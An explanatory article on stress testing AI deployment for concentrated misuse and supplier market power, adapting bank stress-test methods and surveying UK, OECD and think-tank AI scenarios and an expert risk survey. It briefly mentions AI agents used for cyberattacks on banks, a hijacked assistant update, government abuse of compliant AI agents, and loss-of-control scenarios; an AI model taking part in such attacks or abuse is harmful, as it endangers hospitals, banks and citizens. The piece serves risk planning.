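# Scenario analysis and stress testing of AI deployment for concentrated misuse and market power

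## What a stress test of AI deployment is

A stress test of AI deployment checks whether a government, company or market would stay within set limits if something went badly wrong with AI. Deployment means who can use an AI system, on what terms, and with how much freedom to act. Analysts take one possible course of AI progress and use over the next few years, add a severe shock, and work out who would be harmed and how badly. The shock might be a criminal group turning a popular model into a tool for hacking hospitals, or a supplier doubling its prices for customers who cannot switch. Bank supervisors made the method routine after the financial crisis of 2007–09, and most of its vocabulary comes from them.

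Two AI risks need to be stress-tested together: serious misuse that comes from a few actors or spreads through a shared system, and market power held by a few suppliers. Steps that reduce one risk can increase the other, so a government that tests them separately may be satisfied with both results and still choose a bad policy.

### Forecast, scenario and stress test

A forecast states what someone expects to happen, usually with a probability. A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, without a claim that it is the most likely one. People confuse the two because both are presented as stories about the years ahead. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* calls the group's narrative *AI 2027* a "descriptive forecast" and distinguishes it from the scenarios the group writes to find weak points in policy proposals. The Government Office for Science's *AI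 Scenarios 2030* (2026), which British officials use to test policies, describes five futures built from six uncertainties and does not estimate how likely any of them is.

There is a decent case for leaving probabilities out of a stress test. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point out that expert estimates of AI timelines differ by orders of magnitude, and that ranking dangers by likelihood has failed before. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the preparations for it did not allow for spread by people without symptoms, a defining feature of COVID-19.

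Even when nobody assigns probabilities to the scenarios, the choice of scenarios gives some risks more weight than others. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 planning scenarios behind an official US list of emergency capabilities concerned terrorism, and that the list was skewed the same way. Readers also assign their own probabilities. The AI Futures Project warns that people rate an event as likelier when they can easily imagine it, so they tend to treat a detailed scenario as a forecast.

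A stress test puts a scenario to a narrower use, which is to check whether something stays within set limits when a severe shock hits. It has five parts:

- The path is how things change over time within the scenario. For a bank that means the economy; for AI it means capability and deployment.
- The shock is the severe event that the analyst adds to the path.
- Exposure is how much harm or loss would follow if that shock occurred. It varies between organisations: two hospitals can suffer the same AI outage, and the one that kept its paper procedures loses less.
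- The limit is a line that the analyst fixes beforehand and that the organisation must not cross.
- The response is what people do during the shock and once they have the result.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) lists two methods closely related to stress testing. In sensitivity analysis, the analyst changes one factor and observes the effects. In a reverse stress test, the analyst starts from a failure and works back to the shocks that would cause it.

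### The Federal Reserve's 2026 bank test

The clearest example of a stress test is the one that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, runs each year on large banks, 32 of which took part in 2026. The Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026) gives two quarterly paths, from early 2026 to early 2029, for 28 variables such as growth, interest rates and exchange rates. The baseline path stays close to the consensus of private forecasters. The severely adverse path is a global recession that begins when investors suddenly become much less willing to take risks. The Federal Reserve says neither path is its forecast.

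| Variable | Baseline path | Severely adverse path |
|---|---|---|
| US unemployment | 4.6% in early 2026, easing to 4.2% | up from 4.5% to 10% by the third quarter of 2027 |
| House prices | rise gradually | fall 30% |
| Commercial property prices | rise 4–5% a year | fall 39% |
| Share prices | rise 4–5% a year | fall 58% within three quarters |
| Extra yield on BBB corporate bonds over Treasuries | widens to 1.5 points | widens to 5.7 points |

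Ten banks with large trading or custody businesses face additional shocks, which can include the sudden default of their largest counterparty (a firm on the other side of their trades).

The Federal Reserve runs the adverse path and each bank's own data through its models to project losses and income. It measures exposure as money lost. In results published in June, the Federal Reserve (2026) projected losses of about $708 billion across the 32 banks. According to its press release, these included roughly $200 billion on credit cards, $160 billion on commercial and industrial loans, and $75 billion on commercial property.

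Supervisors then compare the losses with capital, which is roughly the shareholders' own money in the bank and absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The strictest measure of capital, common equity tier 1, must stay at or above 4.5% of the bank's risk-weighted assets. For the 32 banks together, this ratio fell from 12.8% to 11.2% at the worst point and ended at 12.7%. The fall is small compared with the losses because banks keep earning interest through the recession, and the models projected more of that income than a year earlier. American Banker reported that every bank passed by at least two percentage points.

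The Federal Reserve normally responds to stress test results by using them to help set how much extra capital each bank must hold. The 2026 test had a pass line, but its results did not change any bank's requirement, because the Federal Reserve's board had already voted to keep requirements unchanged until 2027 while it reviews public comments on its models.

### What carries over to AI

The common shock is the most useful feature to borrow from bank stress tests. Every bank is tested against the same recession, so supervisors can compare banks and see losses that would occur across all of them at once. AI deployment carries a similar risk wherever many organisations rely on the same few models. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026), a theoretical paper on financial markets, criticises current tests for covering economic scenarios but not the simultaneous failure of many firms'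 AI models. It proposes adding an extreme signal that reaches all the models at once and a measure of how similar they are. The counterparty default scenario also carries over almost unchanged, with the default replaced by the loss of an organisation's largest AI supplier.

The pass line is useful too. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes exercises that had none. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, groups of fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members in a crisis in which criminals were exploiting FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing when they should have been responding.

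AI stress tests lack the kind of loss record that bank stress tests use. The Federal Reserve estimates some of its loss models from state and county history, but AI has a short history that quickly becomes outdated. The Government Office for Science cites measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of the length of software tasks that leading models complete about half the time. That length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The measure covers only software work, but it gives reason to doubt loss figures from 2024, when attackers had far weaker tools. For the worst cases, such as a biological attack with AI help, there is hardly any record.

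Capital is even harder to replace in an AI stress test. Bank stress tests can use it as the pass mark because a dollar of capital covers any loss, whether on credit cards or office blocks. Defences against AI risks are not interchangeable in this way, since a vaccine stockpile does nothing about a price rise and a spare supplier does nothing against a pathogen.

Mengesha and colleagues offer a partial substitute. They rate government capabilities, such as cutting off a deployed model, against a library of crisis scenarios. For each pair they judge whether the capability applies, whether a government could field it in time without special preparation, and whether anything else could do the job, and then score its effectiveness and side effects. In their pilot, the capabilities could not simply be added together the way capital can. Some scenarios in which humans lose control of AI needed up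 to 12 of the 13 capabilities they rated, so a government that lacked one might fail altogether. The pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings each, and the team treats the results as tentative. Still, the pattern is plausible, and it suggests that a single score would be a poor measure of a government's preparedness.

An AI test therefore needs several limits, and nobody has agreed on them. In its scenario work, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, counts misuse as large-scale if it causes more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion in economic damage, or a change of more than 3% in an election outcome. These thresholds measure harm, so a ministry can't use them to tell how much protection it has left.

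### Concentrated misuse and market power

Misuse is deliberate use of AI by people to cause harm. Much of it is scattered, with many people committing small frauds. Concentrated misuse takes two forms that have little in common except the scale of the damage.

Misuse by a few actors is the abuse of a powerful system by people with privileged control of it. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay on a computer science blog, gives the example of a government that uses AI agents against its political opponents. The agents would not leak, blow the whistle or resign, as human tax officials might.

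An attacker needs no special privileges to misuse a shared system, and the harm is concentrated because it reaches many victims through that one system. FlowGPT is a hypothetical example. Another would be a hijacked update to an AI assistant that thousands of firms have installed.

Counting users does not distinguish concentrated deployment from concentrated access. Mengesha and colleagues combine the two when they sort some of their scenarios by "how concentrated the deployment or access of the capability is". A model with a hundred million users has widely spread access, but if one company runs it, its deployment is fully concentrated.

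Market power is a supplier's ability to raise prices, worsen terms or refuse supply without losing its customers. If a company sells 70% of the AI transcription that a country's doctors use, but any clinic could switch to a rival over a weekend, the company has little market power despite its size. A company that sells only 2% of all AI services could charge almost any price if it supplied every air traffic control centre and a replacement would need three years of certification. Market shares, and indexes built from them such as the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, may not show this difference.

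CFG's *AI Preparedness* comes closer to what a stress test needs. In its "Big AI" future, the worry is dependence on providers "who could restrict access or extract concessions", which remains a worry even when prices are low. In Transformation Economy, one of the futures from the Government Office for Science, most users rely on systems from two US companies, and AI is still affordable for most purposes. Whether those companies have market power depends on what their customers could do if the price rose or the service stopped, which an analyst can test by simulating either shock.

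### Why the two risks belong in one test

The same decision often affects both the risk of misuse and the risk of concentrated market power. If a company restricts a powerful model to approved users, fewer criminals can reach it, but the company and its approved users gain an advantage over everyone else. If it publishes the model's weights, the parameters that anyone can then download and run, the effects reverse. Windows on Theory describes this as a tension between control and distribution. The Government Office for Science's scores for its future scenarios, from 1 to 5, show the same tension. Open Frontier, with many competing suppliers and widespread malicious use, scores 5 for distribution and 2 for security, while Transformation Economy scores 1 for distribution and 4 for security. The trade-off does not always hold, since the office's Take-Off scenario is weak on both, and the scores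 are expert judgements about imagined worlds. But an analyst who tested only for misuse would tend to favour restricting access to every model.

Scenario feedback also complicates stress tests of AI deployment, because publishing a scenario, acting on it or assuming a shock within it can change the path being tested. For example, a vivid scenario in which criminals use open models may persuade companies to close their models, and the scenario's assumption of many suppliers would then be out of date. Bank supervisors have less trouble with this, because a recession scenario seldom causes a recession.

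As of December 2026, no published exercise seems to test both concentrated misuse and market power in one framework, with a common shock, measured exposures and a pass threshold. CFG comes closest. Its evaluators assessed more than forty policy interventions and kept twenty that do well across five futures, including Big AI and a slower one in which open models spread and are easier to misuse. But they relied on judgement, measured no exposures and set no failure threshold in advance. Mengesha and colleagues put power concentration, biological misuse and cyber misuse in one matrix, but they test what governments can do and leave out suppliers' power over customers.

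Other work examines the risks one at a time. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants about AI-enabled biological threats. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the Bank of England is running scenario analysis and simulations of AI in finance, focusing on "herding" that could deepen a market sell-off. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a framework for financial firms in Britain and Europe, deals mainly with firms' dependence on AI and only in outline with AI as a threat. It leaves AI-enabled attacks on AI-dependent services for later work.

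Anyone who wants to test for misuse and market power together has to combine work from four fields. Future scenarios come from government foresight, the common shock and passing threshold from bank supervision, estimates of misuse from AI safety research, and measures of supplier power from competition policy.

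## Choosing who is tested, how severely and by what exercise

Designers of a scenario that tests for misuse and market power together have to make three choices before they write it, and each limits what the test can find. They choose whose failure to look for, how severe to make the shock, and whether to get the result by arithmetic, computer simulation or an exercise with human participants.

### What can fail, and how

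A single pass mark like the Federal Reserve's will not work for AI stress tests, because ministries, AI developers and insurers fail in different ways. The failure points below are illustrative, not official standards.

| Object of the test | A possible failure point | What the analyst needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| A government's response | Officials cannot cut off a misused model, or replace a lost service, before harm passes an agreed level | How long each decision takes and who may take it |
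| A developer's release plan | Attackers get dangerous help from the model before the developer notices and stops them | How long detection takes, and whether the developer can still withdraw the model |
| A bank | Capital falls below the required ratio, or customers cannot make payments for longer than a set time | Losses, and the time needed to restore systems |
| An insurer | Claims from one event exceed its capital and reinsurance | How many policyholders rely on the same AI system |
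| A policy | An assumption on which the policy depends turns out to be false | Which assumptions those are |

For AI shocks, time is often a better measure than money. A bank with plenty of capital still can't make payments if its systems are down. In a July letter to the UK parliament's Treasury Committee, Bailey (2026), the governor of the Bank of England, wrote that the Bank was considering whether the most critical systems need stronger recovery options. These include a "bare metal rebuild", in which a bank reinstalls its systems from scratch in an isolated environment, and a stand-in facility that keeps a minimum level of service going. A sensible limit for either would be set in hours.

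Whether a release plan passes the test also depends on time. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can close an abuser's account, so the result depends on how long it takes to notice the abuse. Once the developer has published the weights, nobody can withdraw the model, so a plan that relies on withdrawal fails from the start.

Insurers face the risk that many claims may arrive together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms against cyberattacks, expects ten claims a year of $2 million each, and holds $100 million to pay them. In an ordinary bad year with twice the usual claims, it pays out $40 million. If 300 of those firms use the same AI assistant and an attacker hijacks it, the insurer owes $600 million.

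Testing a policy means testing the assumptions it depends on. *From Battlefield to Boardroom* (Janssen, 2026) proposes a procedure for company boards that are about to approve an AI strategy. Reviewers list the strategy's assumptions, write down an observable condition that would make each one false, and grade the evidence as documented, tested, inferred, asserted, contradicted or unknown. Janssen distinguishes this from penetration testing, which checks whether someone can break into a network, and from AI red teaming, in which testers try to get harmful output from a model.

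The procedure would suit public policy too. A rule that restricts the best hacking models to vetted firms assumes, among other things, that criminals cannot get a comparable open model for some time. Bailey wrote that experts think it is only a matter of time before such capability spreads, including through open weights. A test of the rule could therefore suppose that criminals get such a model by a given date and work out which defences would still be unfinished. Janssen presents the procedure as a design not yet validated in real organisations. Even so, its condition that the people who own the plan may not narrow the scope of the review is worth adopting.

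A test can be misleading because the organisation that causes a harm may not be the one that suffers it. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts who is most vulnerable to AI risks and who should deal with them. The panel rated AI users and the general public as the most vulnerable, and the companies that supply computing power, cloud services and data as the least. It gave most of the responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose models. A cloud company could pass any test of its own finances while its customers failed theirs, so a test for market power has to examine the customers.

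A supervisor can also test the links between institutions. In 2025 the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, ran its first system-wide test, with the four major banks and six large pension funds. APRA (2026) described the shock as "severe but plausible". *Super sector's role in crisis times could amplify stress* (Preston, 2025) reports APRA's finding that the pension funds can steady the system in a crisis or make the stress worse. Testing each fund separately would miss the danger, which lies in how the funds' reactions affect the banks.

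### Severe yet plausible

Supervisors want scenarios that are "severe yet plausible". If a scenario is too mild, everyone passes and nobody learns anything, but if it is too far-fetched, managers will ignore the result. For years this was largely a matter of judgement. Figueres, Montero Prieto and colleagues try to quantify it in *A framework to assess the severity of adverse scenarios in EU-wide stress tests*, published by the European Central Bank (ECB) in November 2025. They define severity as the size of the stress relative to a reference, and plausibility as how likely such an extreme event is.

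The ECB team's backward-looking indicator compares the scenario with past crises. For each variable, the average of mild past episodes scores 0 and the worst episode scores 100. If mild recessions had raised unemployment by 2 points on average and the worst had raised it by 8, a scenario with a 5-point rise would score 50. The team can then average the scores, giving more weight to variables that do more damage to bank capital.

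The forward-looking indicators compare the scenario with a projected range of futures. For one of them, the team estimates a statistical model of how eight variables, such as output, unemployment and house prices, move together in each euro area country. They then work out how far the model's random shocks would have to shift to turn the baseline path into the adverse one. They express the shift, called the divergence metric, as the bias of a coin. A fair coin, 0.5, means that no shift is needed, and values near 1 mean an extreme one. In mathematical terms, if *D* is the statistical distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the two sets of shocks and *n* is the number of shocks, the coin's bias is

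*q* = ½ (1 + √(1 − e^(−2*D*/*n*)))

With eight variables over twelve quarters, *n* is 96. A single shock of ten standard deviations would be extreme, and it gives a *q* of about 0.9. The same total shift spread evenly gives the same *q*, but each of the 96 shocks is then about one standard deviation worse than expected, which is a long run of bad luck. The EU's adverse scenarios scored 0.81 in 2020, about 0.93 in 2023 and about 0.90 in 2025. Figueres and colleagues treat 0.8 as a sensible lower bound for a scenario that is severe but plausible.

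Another forward-looking indicator, growth-at-risk, projects the worst 20%, 10% and 5% of outcomes for economic growth, given the level of financial stress. By this measure the 2025 scenario was more severe than the 2023 one, but by the divergence metric it was less severe. So even for banks, which have decades of data, a scenario's severity depends on how it is measured.

The first yardstick needs a set of past crises to fix its 0 and 100, and AI's record of losses is too short to provide one. Cybercrime comes closest, but no comparable series exists for a government abusing AI or a supplier cutting off a whole industry. The forward-looking method partly shares this problem, because its model is fitted to many years of quarterly data, and nobody has twenty years of quarterly figures showing how AI capability, attacks and supplier prices move together.

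What counts as plausible is also changing quickly. Bailey wrote that frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, "raises the bar" for a severe but plausible scenario because it is likely to make cyberattacks faster, more scalable and more complex. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, used three indicative scenarios that depended on how fast firms fix weaknesses, whether new capabilities help attackers more than defenders, and how soon criminals get access to the best models.

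In July, Bailey pointed out that success in simulated environments did not show that models could reliably attack well-defended targets. By October, the security company CrowdStrike had said that a person in China probably used a Chinese-developed AI agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks, according to *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in Khaleej Times. One case doesn't settle how reliable such attacks are, but it is evidence that AI has been used against real banks.

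A severe scenario may not need an attacker. Bailey noted that AI could find so many software flaws that firms have to install fixes much faster and more often, and the rush could cause errors and outages. If the fixes come from suppliers that many banks share, the disruption could affect all those banks at once.

### What 272 experts expect

Without a usable record, analysts fall back on expert judgement. Saeri and colleagues collected such judgements with the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three.

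Each expert estimated severity only for the risks within their own expertise, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. The experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to democracy or rights on a civilisational scale.

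They did this for two assumed futures. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
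| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals for the panel's average. The experts expected mitigation to help less with power centralisation than with the AI race. One called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. When all the experts chose their top three concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, and power centralisation came second, chosen by 23.5%.

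I would not put these percentages straight into a stress test.

The panel consists of AI risk specialists, not forecasters with a track record, and Saeri and colleagues note that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than skilled generalist forecasters do. Some of the experts nominated themselves, which may have attracted the more worried ones. Forecasting tournaments with a far stricter threshold, such as 800 million deaths, have produced probability estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

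The threshold for financial loss is also a problem. The team raised it from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot because some AI risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage a year. If experts added up losses over the five years, a risk causing $10 billion a year would reach $50 billion, half the "catastrophic" threshold, without growing.

The categories are also broader than a stress test needs. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers both national weapons programmes and lone criminals with off-the-shelf tools. "Power centralisation" includes the unequal sharing of AI's benefits. A supplier could also seriously harm its customers without causing anything close to a catastrophe on this scale. Both assumed futures specify what people do about AI but not how capable AI becomes, so experts who imagined slow and fast progress were rating different scenarios. The last round ended before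 the jump in hacking ability that Bailey described in 2026.

The figures are still useful as a rough check on severity. If AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks have a 21% chance of causing catastrophic harm, a scenario that only just crosses the catastrophic threshold is near the edge of the worst fifth of outcomes, which corresponds to the mildest of the ECB team's three growth-at-risk lines. An analyst who wants the worst 5% would need a considerably worse scenario. But if the panel overstated the risk by a factor of four, the scenario at the threshold would be about right for the worst 5%.

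### Starting from the failure

A reverse stress test avoids much of this argument because it begins with the failure. The ECB used one in 2026 for geopolitical risk. According to *Supervisory stress testing expectations and impacts on European banks*, by the financial software company FIS, each of 110 banks had to find a geopolitical scenario that would cut its main capital ratio by at least three percentage points, then trace how the damage would reach the bank.

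Suppose a hospital group uses the method to test its reliance on an AI service. It sends the service 2,000 scans a day, and its own radiologists can read 1,200. The group defines failure as a backlog of more than 4,000 scans. Without the service, the backlog grows by 800 a day and reaches the limit after five days.

The analyst now lists events that could take the service away for more than five days. Criminals could hijack an update, forcing the hospitals to switch the service off until engineers have cleaned it. The supplier could triple its price when the contract ends, and the group could need three weeks to find the money or move to a rival. The first is misuse and the second is market power, but whether the hospitals cope depends on the same five-day limit. If a second supplier can take over within three days, the backlog peaks at 2,400, and the analyst can concentrate on shocks that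 would hit both suppliers, such as the loss of a cloud provider they share.

In reverse tests, supervisors lose the advantages of a common shock because each bank or hospital finds its own worst scenario. The tests also miss any cause that no participant thinks of. A supervisor could address the first problem by collecting the scenarios, identifying the most common cause, and applying it to every institution.

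### Calculation, simulation or tabletop exercise

These three exercises differ mainly in how they represent the people in the scenario. In a calculation, the analyst decides beforehand how everyone reacts. In a simulation, software agents react to one another according to rules or goals. In a tabletop exercise, real people make the decisions, ideally the ones who would handle a real crisis.

Calculations are easy to repeat, so they are good for finding out which assumptions matter. If the hospital's radiologists could read 1,500 scans a day by working overtime, the limit would rise from five days to eight. But a calculation cannot reveal reactions that its designers did not include.

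The Treasury Committee urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms' conduct, to run AI-specific stress tests. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank, replied that it was analysing scenarios for how AI investment, development and adoption could affect the economy and financial markets. The Bank wants to make sure its broader stress tests cover a wide enough range of outcomes. The analysis does not test any bank, so no bank can fail it, but it can show which shocks the existing tests leave out.

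In finance, "AI stress test" can refer to a test against a crash in the share prices of AI companies, which the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) treats as a serious possibility. It can also refer to a test against attackers who use AI, or against AI trading systems that all sell at the same moment. An institution could pass the share-price test without being ready for misuse or for a supplier's power over its customers, because a crash has little to do with either.

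The Bank and its international counterparts are using simulations to study when AI agents that trade in financial markets might act alike, or "herd". Suppose ten funds each have a 10% chance of selling in a given hour. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten sell together is one in ten billion. If all ten follow the same signal from the same model, it is one in ten. Real funds would fall somewhere between, and a simulation can show which conditions make them more likely to sell together. Breeden wrote that the work could also explore how to set the agents' goals so that they take account of public policy. A simulation cannot show whether next year's models will behave like the ones in it. The behaviour the Bank is studying has mostly not happened yet. In April the Financial Policy Committee had found no sign that firms were using the more advanced forms of AI in a way that threatened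 the financial system.

By July the Bank was also adapting its system-wide cyber stress tests. Bailey expected them to give more weight to disruption that hits many firms at once or spreads through shared technology suppliers. This matters more for the joint test of misuse and market power than the trading simulations, because such an attack would expose the same dependence on a few suppliers that gives those suppliers their power.

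APRA, Australia's prudential regulator, plans its first AI stress tests for 2027. It will model hypothetical crises that AI could cause, according to UA.News' *Australia's regulator to conduct AI risk stress tests*, which relays a report by ABC News Australia. APRA's chair, John Lonsdale, said that large institutions were not yet adequately prepared. *APRA warns AI and technology dependencies are reshaping financial system risks* (Recamara, 2026) reports that 80 of the top 100 service providers are offshore. An Australian supervisor may have little direct power over those companies, so the tests will probably have to focus on how well Australian firms manage without them.

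APRA has some practice with mixed shocks. Australian and New Zealand regulators recently ran a joint bank stress test that combined an oil shock, a deep recession and a cyberattack. Martin (2026) reports in *Banks hold up in first joint trans-Tasman stress test since 2017* that the banks kept lending. For AI, the harder part may be knowing which banks depend on which suppliers. APRA says in its 2026–27 corporate plan that it will formalise its collection of data on important service providers, including common technology platforms. Without such data, a supervisor can model the failure of a large AI supplier but has to guess how many banks would fail with it.

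In July the ECB gave banks until the end of October to say how they would counter AI-enabled cyber threats, including through better backup and recovery, according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times. A person familiar with the supervisors' thinking, cited in the report, said that euro area banks also had to map their use of AI, including at outside suppliers, and make sure they could switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. Significant gaps remained at some firms.

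These demands can show whether a bank knows what it depends on, but showing that the recovery would work takes a rehearsal. In Janssen's grading, a written plan can move an assumption from "asserted" to "documented" at best, and an assumption counts as "tested" only after an operational test, simulation or similar check.

Tabletop exercises test how people make decisions together, which spreadsheets handle worst. The FlowGPT exercises revealed that officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis. No calculation would have found that, because an analyst would have assumed that the government would recognise a crisis. The exercises cannot measure how much damage a real attack would do, because the organisers write the consequences. One group's decisions also do not show what another group would decide, though repeating the exercise in three countries helps.

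Banks can use shared scenarios in their own exercises. Breeden mentions a taskforce of British authorities and financial firms that has published two severe but plausible scenarios in which attackers use new AI technologies. If many firms rehearse the same two, supervisors can compare their responses, though this would not show whether rehearsals lead to better decisions later. To check that for company boards, Janssen suggests having them review an AI strategy with and without the list of graded assumptions, then comparing what they notice and what conditions they set.

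The exercises are more useful together. Suppose a tabletop exercise shows that a health ministry needs four days to agree to send patients elsewhere and two more to arrange the transfers. An analyst can put those six days into the hospital calculation, where the backlog reaches its limit after five days.

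## Building paths of AI capability and deployment

The hospital calculation uses today's figures. By 2029 the hospitals might send the AI service 3,000 scans a day and have enough radiologists to read only 600. If the service failed then, the backlog would reach its limit in under two days instead of five. A stress test for a later year needs a path that projects such numbers.

### Six uncertainties and five scenarios

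British officials have been building paths of this kind since 2023, beginning with the five scenarios in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*. They looked for "critical uncertainties", meaning factors that are both very important to the future of AI and highly uncertain. The 2023 report used five, and the office's June 2026 update uses six because it separates how widely people use AI from how AI affects jobs. Officials score each one from 1 to 5.

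| Critical uncertainty | A score of 1 in 2030 | A score of 5 in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Progress slows, and AI struggles with long, open-ended tasks | AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks |
| Distribution and model access | A few companies and countries monopolise the best models, and open models lag far behind | Many compete, and open and closed models are about equal |
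| Security | Malfunctions and malicious use are severe and widespread | AI acts as intended, and misuse is rarer and milder |
| Adoption | Use is regular but uneven, with tight limits on what AI may do alone | AI works throughout the economy with wide autonomy |
| Labour displacement | AI mostly helps workers | AI mostly replaces them |
| Global cooperation | Rivalry brings conflict and broken supply chains | Rivalry continues, but countries agree shared standards |

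The ends of each scale are the extremes the office considers plausible for 2030. A capability score of 1 therefore still means AI substantially better than the systems of mid-2026, and a security score of 5 still allows for some malicious use.

In the 2023 round, two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties gave 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations. The team checked the outcomes in pairs and discarded combinations that were implausible or incoherent. This is quicker than judging all 32 combinations separately, because ruling out one pair removes eight of them. Thirteen remained, and experts voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative. They did not vote on likelihood, so the final five are not necessarily the most probable futures.

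| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 |

The scores are less reliable than they look, since an annex to the same document gives Slow Burn a 2 for distribution, while the scenario itself has a 3.

Six five-point scales allow 15,625 combinations, and the five scenarios cover very few of them. None combines a capability of 3 or more with wide distribution and poor security, which is a gap for misuse testing. The office's reason is that it expects fast progress to need so much data and computing power that a few large companies would control access. Yet it also reports that progress is very fast now and that open-weight models match closed ones after about three months. Someone testing for misuse should add a sixth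 scenario in which strong models are easy to get and defences are weak.

### Capability without deployment: the OECD's paths

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments on policy, takes a narrower approach. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty et al., 2026) describes four paths and rates AI on nine abilities, from language to robotics, on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. It also projects METR's measure of software task length, based on the time a human expert would need, to mid-2030.

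| OECD path | Assumption about task length | Software task length, mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Reaches double the 2025 level, then stops | 4 hours |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | Keeps doubling at the current rate, about every seven months | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling is 10% faster than the last | More than a month |

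Small differences in the assumption add up quickly. If the first doubling takes *d* months and each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before, then *n* doublings take

*T* = *d* (*r*ⁿ − 1) / (*r* − 1)

With *d* = 7, five doublings take 35 months at a constant rate, 63 months if each takes 30% longer than the last, and 29 months if each takes 10% less time than the last. The accelerating version is suitable for drawing a curve to 2030 but not much further, because the formula gives an infinite task length after about 70 months.

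The OECD (2025) planned to assess how likely each path was, but the finished paper gives no probabilities. The experts Hobbs and colleagues consulted mostly expected something between Progress Slows and Progress Continues, but they had low confidence in this and thought a much wider range was plausible.

Hobbs and colleagues treat adoption, regulation and ownership mainly as things that could speed up or slow down capability, and do not specify who can use the systems or at what price. A stress tester therefore has a lot to add, but can combine any capability path with any pattern of deployment.

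The OECD variants are also useful because AI may improve unevenly. In one variant of Progress Stalls, AI gets better at coding and mathematics while its other capabilities stay at 2025 levels. An analyst who chose a stalled path as the mild case in a cyberattack stress test could badly underestimate the threat, since coding is the skill that matters most to attackers.

### Speed and concentration: the CFG scenarios

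The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* covers deployment and geopolitics as well as capability. It describes five scenarios, Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, each with two endings. It positions them, approximately, by how fast AI progresses and by whether one dominant developer or several competitors build the most advanced systems.

The team began with 25 factors and, according to CFG's account of the method, kept nine that would change important decisions and were as independent of one another as possible. It dropped job losses, for example, because they would largely result from how autonomous AI becomes. The team turned each of the nine into a yes-or-no question with a definition. For "powerful open-weight models", the answer is yes if the public can download at least one model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations. For "clear front-runner", it is yes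 if one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors.

Nine such questions give 512 combinations. The team used its judgement to discard those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, rather than sampling from the full set. It removed combinations with an arms race between the United States and China but no AI that can automate AI research, because it thought governments would not treat weaker AI as a national security priority. It grouped the rest into about ten stories, then revised them with help from twenty outside experts.

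CFG discarded the combination in which powerful open-weight models spread without large-scale misuse. It did so to keep the number of scenarios manageable and because it thought the harmful cases more useful for policy, not because it thought the harmless ones unlikely. The closest published scenario is A Bright Winter, in which open models keep prices low and big organisations' defences hold, but AI has largely stopped improving. A ministry that compared open and restricted release using only these scenarios would probably find open release dangerous, partly because CFG had already removed the futures in which it went well.

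CFG's concentration variable also describes who develops the best models, but an analyst can't infer from that alone who can use them. Three companies could develop all the leading models and sell them to anyone with a credit card, or only to one country's armed forces.

### Following one story all the way through

Some authors follow one future in detail instead of comparing several. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* in 2021 as a single timeline of AI progress, and later worked on *AI 2027* at the AI Futures Project. A single story can show whether a plan makes sense from one month to the next, but not how wide the range of futures is.

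The AI Futures Project calls this use "scenario scrutiny". Someone with a policy proposal writes a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. At each step the writer asks what happens next, and whether every government and company has already acted in its own best interest. If a company could gain by breaking an agreement and doesn't, the writer has to explain why.

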